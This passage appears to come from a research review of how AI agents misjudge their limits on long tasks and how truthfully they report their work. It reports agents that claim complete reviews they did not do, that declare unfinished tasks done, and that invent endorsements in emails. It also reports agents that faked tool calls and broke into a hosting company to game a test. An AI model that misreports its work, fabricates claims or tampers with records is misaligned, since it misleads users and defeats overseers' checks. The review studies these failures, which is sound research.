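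About 84% of failed terminal and software runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct. The researchers call these failures silent because nothing in the last step shows that the task is unsolved. The 84% includes failures in which annotators found no mistake at any step, which end on a correct step by definition. Without them, the share is a little over 70%. About 91% of all steps in the terminal and software runs were correct, so a step picked at random would usually look fine too. Even so, a supervisor who reads only the end of a run will miss most failures.

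### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in its reasoning. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven. In 72.6% of runs, they either kept working without correcting the mistake or declared the task done.

Rahman and colleagues describe failing to recover, failing to notice and carrying on regardless as the "failure signature" of long tasks. All three occurred together in 13.7% of runs. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in about 19%, so they don't seem to form a single syndrome. They coincided less often than that mainly because software and terminal agents failed in different ways.

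| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task when annotators found no mistake | about 76% | about 50% |
| Solved the task after a mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Solved it after a mistake the agent noticed | 76% | 18% |
| Solved it after a mistake the agent didn't notice | 76% | 16% |

The top row follows from the published counts. The bottom two rows probably cover fewer runs, because nobody can tell whether an agent noticed something unless its reasoning is visible.

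Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway. Rahman and colleagues attribute these recoveries to feedback from tests, which reveal errors the agent's own reasoning misses and confirm when a repair has worked. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check a fix. In the science runs, which had little automatic feedback, agents typically missed the mistake and didn't recover, though only 38 of those runs contained a mistake.

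Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the kinds of work differ in other ways. Terminal tasks were harder even when the annotators found no mistake. In software, a mistake lowered the success rate by only about 4 points, so many of those mistakes may have done little harm. A stronger experiment would give agents the same bugs to fix with and without access to the tests.

The bottom two rows matter most to the question of self-knowledge. Agents that noticed their mistake solved the task hardly more often than agents that didn't. This looks like another gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it, although agents may mostly notice the worst mistakes, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing. They may also have known what was wrong but lacked the skill to fix it. The researchers call the results on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples are smaller.

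Missing an error is also different from misjudging an ability. A programmer may know that a third of their fixes contain a bug and still miss the bug in today's fix. Missed errors could still distort an agent's forecasts during a run, which may be why the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study grew more confident on tasks they went on to fail.

The runs were not very long either. They averaged 28 steps in software, 33 in the terminal and 10 in science, and each had a fixed goal that somebody else had written. These records would therefore not include an agent losing track of its purpose after three weeks, as some did in the AI Village.

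### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues also asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in flawed runs by other agents. The best model picked the right step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 picked a step within three of the right one about half the time. The models did better on the short science runs, where the best score was 63.2%.

Agents may therefore miss their own mistakes for reasons that have little to do with whose mistakes they are. A model reading another agent's trajectory also struggles to identify where the run went wrong, even when it can see all of it. If agents mainly had trouble seeing their own mistakes, the model should have found this much easier.

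The skill seems learnable. The researchers trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 terminal and software runs with labelled steps. They first trained it to reproduce explanations that another model had written for each label, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

Because most steps are correct, the researchers needed a reward that didn't favor labeling every step correct. They multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout labels as correct by the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that called every step correct would score 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 without it finding a single mistake. The researchers also gave some credit for judging correctly whether the run contained a mistake at all.

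Rahman and colleagues report that Scout was better than the frontier models at finding the first mistake in a run, including in the science runs, which it had never seen in training. They then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task.

| Benchmark | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attempt chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
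| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini is about five tasks. Most of Scout's training data also came from terminal work. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing with Gemini 3 Flash gave 77.4%, only three tasks in 500 behind Scout. Scout read complete attempts and picked one, which requires running every task several times. The agents did not correct themselves, and whether Scout could interrupt a run in time to save it remains untested.

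### Long workflows on a desktop computer

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and often involve several applications. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by following a tutorial, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and filling in an old web form. New messages can arrive while the agent is working, and in some tasks it has to ask a simulated user for missing information. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time.

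The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. It averaged 54.8% on partial credit, which the researchers awarded for about 27 checkpoints per task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task.

Some of this collapse happens because longer tasks have more checkpoints to miss. An agent that gets each checkpoint right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fully complete a task with 27 checkpoints 25% of the time and one with 54 checkpoints only 6% of the time. Its partial score would average 95% on both. Real agents scored far lower on partial credit, so they had other problems too, but the share of tasks completed can drop sharply even if agents don't get worse as they go.

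The researchers found that agents could usually click and write code well enough. Their failures fell into five groups:

- They lost or overlooked information, including instructions they had already read.
- They acted on a screen that had changed since they last looked at it.
- They misunderstood specialised files such as engineering drawings.
- They submitted work without checking it.
- They forgot details they had gathered earlier.

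In one purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading a request, and a later message corrected the budget and the approved suppliers. Agents had often settled on a plan by then and didn't revise it. In another task, weaker agents submitted an application without the required proof of funds, although they could have asked the user for it.

Agents spent less than 7% of their steps recovering from errors and repairing them. This could be because they don't notice their mistakes, or because they notice them but can't think of a remedy. In one run, the agent correctly saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space but didn't use that information. It downloaded 372 MB of audio, and the disk then filled up.

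These results also give reason not to treat METR's horizon as a general measure of what agents can do. An agent with a constant failure rate and a 12-hour horizon should complete a 1.6-hour task 91% of the time. Opus 4.8, a later model than the one with the 12-hour horizon, completed about a fifth of the desktop tasks. The gap is partly due to strict scoring, because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task, and agents are still clumsy with screens. But length alone clearly doesn't determine how hard a task is for an agent, since only 11% of the desktop tasks that people could finish in half an hour were also easy for the agents.

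### How long tasks differ from short ones

In a typical short test, an agent answers one question and then moves to the next. Long, open-ended work differs in several ways that affect how well an agent knows its own limits.

| | Short test | Long, open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The examiner | The agent |
| When feedback comes | Soon after each answer | Sometimes only at the end, or never |
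| Whether errors carry over | No, each question starts afresh | Yes, later steps build on earlier ones |
| Who decides the work is finished | The examiner | The agent |
| What a wrong self-estimate costs | One wrong answer | Possibly days of work |

When errors carry over, a small error rate per step becomes a large failure rate for the whole task. A model that answers 99% of separate quiz questions correctly would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time if it had the same accuracy on each step and every step had to be right. A quiz score can therefore lead the model, or its user, to greatly overestimate what it can complete.

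An agent's misjudgment of its own limits also matters more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour half-life but estimates it at 24 hours. On a 15-minute task, it predicts a 99.3% chance of success when the actual chance is 98.6%. On a 12-hour task it predicts 71% when the actual chance is 50%, and on a 24-hour task it predicts 50% when the actual chance is 25%. The same wrong estimate produces all three gaps, but a test made up of short tasks would barely detect it. An agent may also do damage before it fails a long task. Rahman and colleagues' classifying model flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, and labeled three quarters of them irreversible.

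Feedback can protect an agent from its misjudgements, as it seems to do in software. METR's original study found that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, or where they had to look for relevant information themselves. Real work often presents both difficulties. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges its tasks are unusually forgiving. A program can score all of them, few require an agent to economise on a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

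Stopping errors, such as declaring an unfinished task done, made up only 2.7% of the mistakes Rahman and colleagues classified in the step-by-step records. They appeared almost entirely in the last third of a run, where they reached about 6%. The count understates their importance, because an agent can send an invalid command many times in a run but usually stops only once.

### A difference of kind or only of length

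If long tasks were just short tasks joined together, researchers could predict an agent's success on them from its failure rate on short ones. Carried-over errors and the harm from a wrong estimate mostly fit this pattern, since both grow smoothly with the number of steps. Self-conditioning makes later steps less reliable than earlier ones, so the prediction is too optimistic. But researchers could measure that decline and correct for it, so it doesn't make long tasks different in kind from short ones.

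Whether an agent has to set its own scope and decide when to stop doesn't depend on the length of the task. An agent given 200 steps to fix a bug doesn't choose the bug, and the project's tests largely determine whether it has finished. The AI Village agents had to choose the size of their own human-subjects study, and they planned for 126 participants and for rooms they didn't have. A longer bug-fixing task would not have tested their ability to make that choice. Feedback tends to come later on long tasks, but a long programming job can have constant feedback and a short piece of advice may get none.

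Newer evidence suggests that open-endedness makes tasks harder for agents, though it can't isolate the effect. In November 2026, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included longer tasks and ones that call for more judgement. Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models may have been unable to design a good test, or unable to tell that their designs were bad. Asking the models to predict how the staff would rate each design would help to separate these two explanations.

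Data from ordinary work support the same conclusion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of research tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Real work differs from METR's tasks in feedback, scope and tidiness, so this comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters. Still, it suggests that treating a horizon measured on well-defined tasks as the length of job an agent can manage by itself is risky.

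Researchers could separate the effects of length and openness by varying one at a time. In the university department's study, a long but fixed task would be to send a finished questionnaire to 400 addresses, chase the replies for a week and tabulate the answers. A short but open task would be to spend the morning finding out something useful about how people choose a doctor. An agent that forgets things or builds on its errors should do worse on the long task. An agent that misjudges what it can do might fail the short one in the first minute by planning to interview people in the waiting room, which it can't do.

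## Audits of what agents report having done

When the department's agent finishes its week of work, the staff will probably read its final report and not the hundreds of steps behind it. Software developers do much the same with coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that an agent resuming the work in a new session also depends on records of earlier work. A false statement in these accounts can therefore mislead both the user and the next agent.

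An audit looks for such statements by comparing the report with the trajectory, though it can't show directly whether the agent believed them.

### Reviews that left files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review jobs. Depending on the job, the agent must audit the security of a billing service, check an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog. Each job has 100 to 519 files. The prompt asks for a one-page brief and an account of how the agent scoped its review.

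The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Every tool worked and no file was missing. The material for each job fitted into the context of all eight proprietary models, so those agents could have read everything.

A file counted as read if a tool had returned at least one line found only in that file. For each incomplete run, a judging model, Claude Opus 4.8, used the finished report and the list of unread files to decide whether the report claimed a full review, failed to mention that files were unread, or disclosed it. The table shows results for six of the models.

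| Model | Runs with unread files | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

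The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The omission is more serious because the prompt had asked the agent how it scoped its review.

The 67.9% figure isn't very damning by itself, because someone who has to write one page about a system's main risks might sensibly search for the relevant files and skip the rest, as long as they say so. The count of misleading reports is lenient in one respect, since an agent that saw only one line of every file could claim to have read everything in full without being counted as overclaiming. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

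The researchers developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and would probably be lower for everyday requests.

Runs that had covered less than a tenth of the 519 documents claimed a complete review about as often as runs that had covered nearly all of them. This suggests that most false claims don't come from agents sincerely believing they had read everything. An agent could miss a few documents by accident, but it is hard to overlook 400, so honest mistakes should become rarer as the gap grows. The agents that had covered less than a tenth either never checked what they had opened or checked and claimed completeness anyway.

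Another observation in the paper looks more like a sincere mistake. The researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. A model can therefore overlook evidence even when it is in the prompt, as the faulty line was here.

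### Missed defects and subagents

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job's files, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

Claims of completion can conceal substantive failures, as the researchers conclude, but a false claim is a poor guide to how many defects an agent missed. Agents that admitted their work was incomplete missed 76.8% of the defects. All the incomplete runs together missed 57.5%, nearly the same as the runs with false claims. The admissions had a high miss rate partly because many came from the proofs job, where the defects were harder to spot. Detection depended on whether agents had read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen every relevant line and 1.8% when they hadn't. False claims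 do their harm afterwards, because they leave the user with no reason to check the work again.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it would help to use subagents, which take on part of a job and report back to the main agent. In 1,200 extra runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers required subagents in half and prohibited them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
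|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents improved the reviews, but a larger share of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. For a user, though, the overall chance of receiving a misleading report matters more, and it was about a third lower when the agent had to delegate (last row of the table, calculated from the published counts).

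The remaining gaps were also smaller with subagents. The averages imply that an incomplete review left about 8% of the files unread with subagents and about 23% without them. A main agent could more easily overlook a small gap in good faith, especially when subagents had done much of the reading. More capable models within each family were no more likely to disclose a gap.

### Reports from everyday coding

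Reviewing hundreds of files is an unusual request, so Yang and colleagues measured how often false reports occur in ordinary work. They sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and checked 435 work reports against the record of the session before each report. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%).

"Unfaithful" here is broader than overclaiming. It covers any claim about the work that the records contradict or don't fully support, even one that later turns out to be true. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a much stricter standard and reports severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. The two figures are compatible if most unfaithful claims are fairly minor or go only a little beyond the evidence.

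Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one, a user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this would ensure they existed, but the user got the same errors after restarting the server. The agent's code discarded every instruction it was meant to run because each one began with a comment.

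That agent had made a real change and probably expected it to work, but it mistakenly reported this expectation as a result. On average, dealing with a challenged claim took 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

Other false reports are harder to explain as optimism. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' reports with their trajectories and the feedback they had received. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation checked out, although a judge had told it one round earlier that there were no matching citations. GPT-5.6 Sol made a milder mistake. It described how its final program behaved on two trial cases without ever having run that version of the file. It may have assumed that a late edit had changed nothing.

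The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A user can therefore trust a report of a shortfall more than a report of success. The pattern also suggests that the errors aren't random, since a merely careless agent should sometimes report failure when it had succeeded. But careless agents would have had few chances to make that mistake if most of the finished work had shortcomings.

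Yang and colleagues tested whether a model could use the trajectory to catch unfaithful claims by giving GPT-6 Astra each report, the steps before it, and guidance on the kinds of false claim they had found. The model scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points higher than when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. By contrast, the best frontier model in Rahman and colleagues' study found the first mistake in only about a third of terminal runs. Checking a stated claim against a record seems to be much easier than finding a mistake nobody has pointed out, so agents could probably correct many of their own reports if they reread their trajectories first.

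### What the Village agents told outsiders

Agents can make false claims to outsiders, just as they can in reports to users. In two weeks, four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most contained falsehoods. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

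Some of the emails promoted a tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to help people find out which benefits they qualified for. Only the charity Heifer International replied, and it turned the agents down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

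This started with a misreading, and agents can sincerely repeat another agent's mistake, as they did with o3's contact list. Opus 4.1 is harder to excuse because it had received one of the refusals itself. Its notes contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim. Tekofsky's best guess is that the agents held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

That explanation doesn't work for the emails about a puzzle game, because no colleague had supplied a false claim. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the game in class, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers and figures for the number of players. In its reasoning, it mentioned that such figures would demonstrate relevance but didn't mention where they would come from.

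Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first and began to make things up after five to ten. GPT-5 sent seven emails and also invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful. Yet it had blamed its own misclicks on broken software, so an agent can be honest with other people while being badly wrong about itself. Seven emails is a small sample, though, and the Claude agents might have looked nearly as honest if they had stopped at seven.

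When Tekofsky wrote this account, AI Digest had not noticed any agent stating in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lying. It later searched 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something. Some of the fabrication was therefore deliberate. The rate doesn't measure the share of false claims that were deliberate, because most summaries probably concern clicks and searches, where an agent has nothing to fabricate. A summary can also leave out an intention that was in the full reasoning, so the search can't show that the other false claims were innocent.

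### A secret in a mailbox

Some false reports come from agents misunderstanding what their tools can do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Each agent had email, a chat server and its own virtual machine, and could change its own instructions. In several cases, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed that they hadn't.

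One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash let slip that the secret existed, she told it to delete the email, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered what it called a "nuclear" solution, checked that she really wanted it, and announced that it had reset the email account. In fact it had disabled its own email program, losing access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone.

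Ash seems to have misunderstood how its mailbox worked. Deceit is unlikely, because Ash was open about what it was going to do. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents could handle tasks such as sending email and running commands but lacked the self-model they needed to recognise when a task was beyond them. The researchers were trying to cause failures and chose cases to illustrate different kinds, so the study doesn't show how often such reports occur.

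### Misalignment or poor self-assessment

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models are misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense". He says they oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, and he disagrees that such false reports are mainly honest mistakes. His evidence is mostly his own experience of running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects.

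Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly to the detriment of its other objectives. He suspects something closer to motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models are pursuing a coherent plan or sabotaging the work. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, but he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest.

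A model may report weak results as sound because it can't tell the difference, without any wish to impress. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, because he defines misalignment by behaviour, whether or not the model knows its report is false. He also accepts that, for many of his examples, it isn't clear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is ability. The distinction matters because a model that can't judge its work needs better checks, while one that knowingly oversells it might learn to satisfy those checks.

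The reply is convincing for claims about quality. Kaddour and colleagues found that models reviewing finished code could barely tell working fixes from broken ones, and the agent with the database problem seems to have made an ordinary programming mistake. Greenblatt's own experience also offers some support. He found AI reviewers surprisingly easy to fool, and an agent's misleading write-up could convince a reviewer even when he had told the reviewer to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

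Poor judgement is a much less convincing explanation for false claims about actions. An agent doesn't need good judgement to know whether it opened a file, since its trajectory contains every file it opened. Claude Opus 5 usually rated its finished programs too low in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiments, yet it claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete reviews. A general tendency to overrate itself can't easily explain both results.

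Greenblatt reports that when he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. This is the best evidence from everyday use that the model could have known its work was incomplete when it first reported on it. However, the question may have prompted the model to review its work for the first time, in which case the original report was careless rather than knowingly false. A model that tends to agree with a doubtful user might also say it hadn't finished when it had. Asking the same question of agents that had finished would show how often this happens.

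He also noticed that the models tended to skip the harder parts of a project, where a gap wouldn't be immediately apparent. When an AI reviewer pointed out an omission, they often made excuses, but they were much more responsive when a human user hinted at one. An inability to judge the work could explain why the models skipped the harder parts, but not why their response depended on who raised the omission.

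The models sometimes gave the excuse that they had run out of time when there was no time limit. Greenblatt finds it hard to tell whether they believed this, but it is plausible that they did, because agents that can't see a clock often misjudge how long they have been working.

The clearest evidence of deliberate falsification comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found that agents that expected a scorer to read their trajectories had tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent would not fake a tool call because it misjudged its own abilities. Auditors have to assume that trajectories are genuine, and this incident shows that they may not be.

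### What developers measure

Developers now test their own models for overclaiming and publish the results in system cards, the safety and capability documents that accompany a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", which would lead the main agent to make false reports unintentionally. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, so OpenAI agrees with Greenblatt at least in calling it misaligned.

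Greenblatt is sceptical of how much such cards reveal. He writes that Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very well-aligned models, but the models often seemed misaligned when he used them. He attributes part of the difference to his unusually difficult tasks and part to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own measurements. He suggests commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest.

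In April 2026, he also gave these problems about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance of almost completely disappearing, on tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He was less sure about overselling than about stopping early. OverclaimBench's September results on newer models show little sign of improvement in honesty about unfinished work, although its file-review tasks are narrower than the research projects he had in mind.

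## Proposed causes, and the interventions that test them

Researchers have proposed four main causes for agents misjudging their limits. Agents may plan like the people whose writing they learned from, their training may reward guessing, they may lose facts when the harness compresses their memory, or they may judge their own work too leniently. Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing it and seeing what changes.

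An intervention can make an agent complete more work, or it can only make the agent more cautious. For example, an agent might complete 35 of 100 tasks and fail the other 65. If a change to its training makes it decline 50 of the tasks it would have failed, it fails only 15, which saves its user a lot of trouble, but it still completes 35. If the change made it decline all 100, it would have no failures but would also complete no tasks.

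### Planning as a human would

Language models learn largely from text that people wrote about people, in which someone who runs a study has a body and can usually book a room. An agent that follows this pattern will include rooms and human experimenters in its study plans, as the AI Village's agents did. Kirgis and colleagues similarly suspected that their research agents had a human idea of how much work fits into a day.

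Agents don't simply mistake themselves for people, though. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a task would take, the models gave much shorter times for themselves than for a human professional. Agents may follow the human pattern mainly when nothing in the request makes them consider what they are.

The obvious test is to tell the agent what it can do and what resources it has. The Village's organisers did this informally, and the agents then ran an online survey, which suggests the correction helped them complete more and didn't just make them careful. But the organisers also gave them other advice and had no uncorrected group. A proper trial would give several copies of one agent the same open-ended goal and tell only half of them that they had no body or budget. The other half could get an equally long list of irrelevant facts, in case any extra instructions make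 agents plan more carefully.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether telling a model its real odds corrects its confidence. Ten models competed in three-round policy debates, and each privately estimated its chance of winning after every speech. In some debates, a model faced a copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable, so the only sensible estimate was 50%. The models' average estimate after their first speech was 64.1%. In a separate set of these debates, the prompt also stated that their chance was exactly 50%, and the average fell to 50.0%.

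However, that average combines Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36% with GPT-4o mini at 57%. A model can also repeat a number from its prompt without relying on it. By the last speech, confidence had risen to 57.1% in the models told their odds and 75.2% in the others. Telling models their odds therefore greatly lowered their starting confidence and slowed the later rise by about a third. If a model's confidence starts to drift within three speeches, telling an agent its limits once at the start of a week's work may not be enough.

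A developer can easily list an agent's tools and budget, but has to measure its success rate, and a single average doesn't help the agent tell which tasks it will complete. If GPT-5.2-Codex had known that it would fix only 35 of the 100 bugs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and a dollar had been at stake on each, it should have declined them all. That would have saved money, but the 35 bugs it did fix would have remained.

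### Scores that reward guessing

Students who don't know an answer often guess, because a blank earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the tests developers use to train and compare language models reward guessing in the same way.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model answers "I don't know" to the other 40 questions. The second model guesses, and gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

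| Points for a wrong answer | Score of the model that admits uncertainty | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| −1 | 60 | 36 |
| −3 | 60 | −28 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, in the first row, the model that guesses scores higher even though it made 32 false statements and the other made none. Kalai and colleagues show that if a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

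"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular tests. Nine scored answers as simply right or wrong, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. The nine include SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs. A coding agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix and calls it finished. An agent trained on such scores would have little reason to learn when to stop.

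Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a confidence of exactly t, answering is worth

t × 1 − (1 − t) × t/(1 − t) = 0,

the same as admitting uncertainty, so a model should answer only when its confidence is higher. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which would make the threshold two thirds.)

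They recommend adding such thresholds to established tests, including SWE-bench, but didn't try it. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered to models were similar, since a penalty equal to the reward sets the threshold at 50%. The models still accepted too many because they overestimated their chances of success, so stating a penalty helps only if the model has a realistic idea of its chances. Some models became more selective after losing money on earlier contracts, so penalties may work better as part of training than when stated in a prompt.

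### Rewards for calibration

A more direct test of the theory is to change what training rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence, q, with each answer. The model's reward was

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A confident mistake costs the model nearly a full point, and a mistake it made with a confidence of zero costs nothing. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its best policy is to report q = p, and its average reward is then

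p − p(1 − p) = p².

This is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so in theory the model gains nothing by giving worse answers to improve its forecasts.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a calibration reward on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained a second copy with a reward for right answers only. The two copies were almost equally accurate, at 62.1% with the calibration reward and 63.0% without it, but the calibration error was 0.03 with the reward and 0.37 without it.

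The copy trained only on right answers was wrong 37% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.37 and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, both of which one would expect from a model that was always certain.

On other sets of questions, ordinary training raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, which is some evidence that right-or-wrong rewards can cause overconfidence. But on the original questions it reduced the error below its initial 0.53, presumably because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed very high.

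Training with the calibration reward lowered the error on the other sets to 0.21, but the reward may not be the only cause. The copy trained with it also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence, whereas the researchers asked the other copy for a confidence only after its training. Damani and colleagues suggest that this extra reasoning may be one reason the better calibration carried over to new questions.

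These models answered questions without tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested small agents that used either a search engine or a program that runs code, and measured each agent's confidence on questions it got wrong in every setting. On one set of factual questions, average confidence was 88% without a tool, 90% with a search engine, and 95% after reinforcement learning on using the search engine. On one set of competition mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered average confidence from 97% to 92%, and reinforcement learning lowered it further to 87%.

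Training on results therefore doesn't always make overconfidence worse. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A search engine nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, whereas faulty code often produces an error message. This explanation is consistent with step-by-step records of long runs, where software agents with tests to rely on recovered from their mistakes much more often than other agents.

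Xuan and colleagues tried Damani and colleagues' reward on three search agents, each on three sets of questions. It greatly improved calibration but reduced accuracy in eight of the nine cases. The reward's formula helps explain the drop in accuracy. An agent that raises its chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% gains an average of 0.1 points under ordinary scoring, but only 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 points under the calibration reward. A hopeless answer given with zero confidence earns 0, and an attempt with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, earns an average of 0.01. The agent therefore loses almost nothing by giving up on hard questions.

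They fixed this by giving any right answer at least 1 point and any wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy then rose in six of the nine cases and fell by less than one percentage point in the other three. The improvement in calibration was smaller.

The table compares agents trained with and without a calibration reward, including the text-game agent from Hathidara's study.

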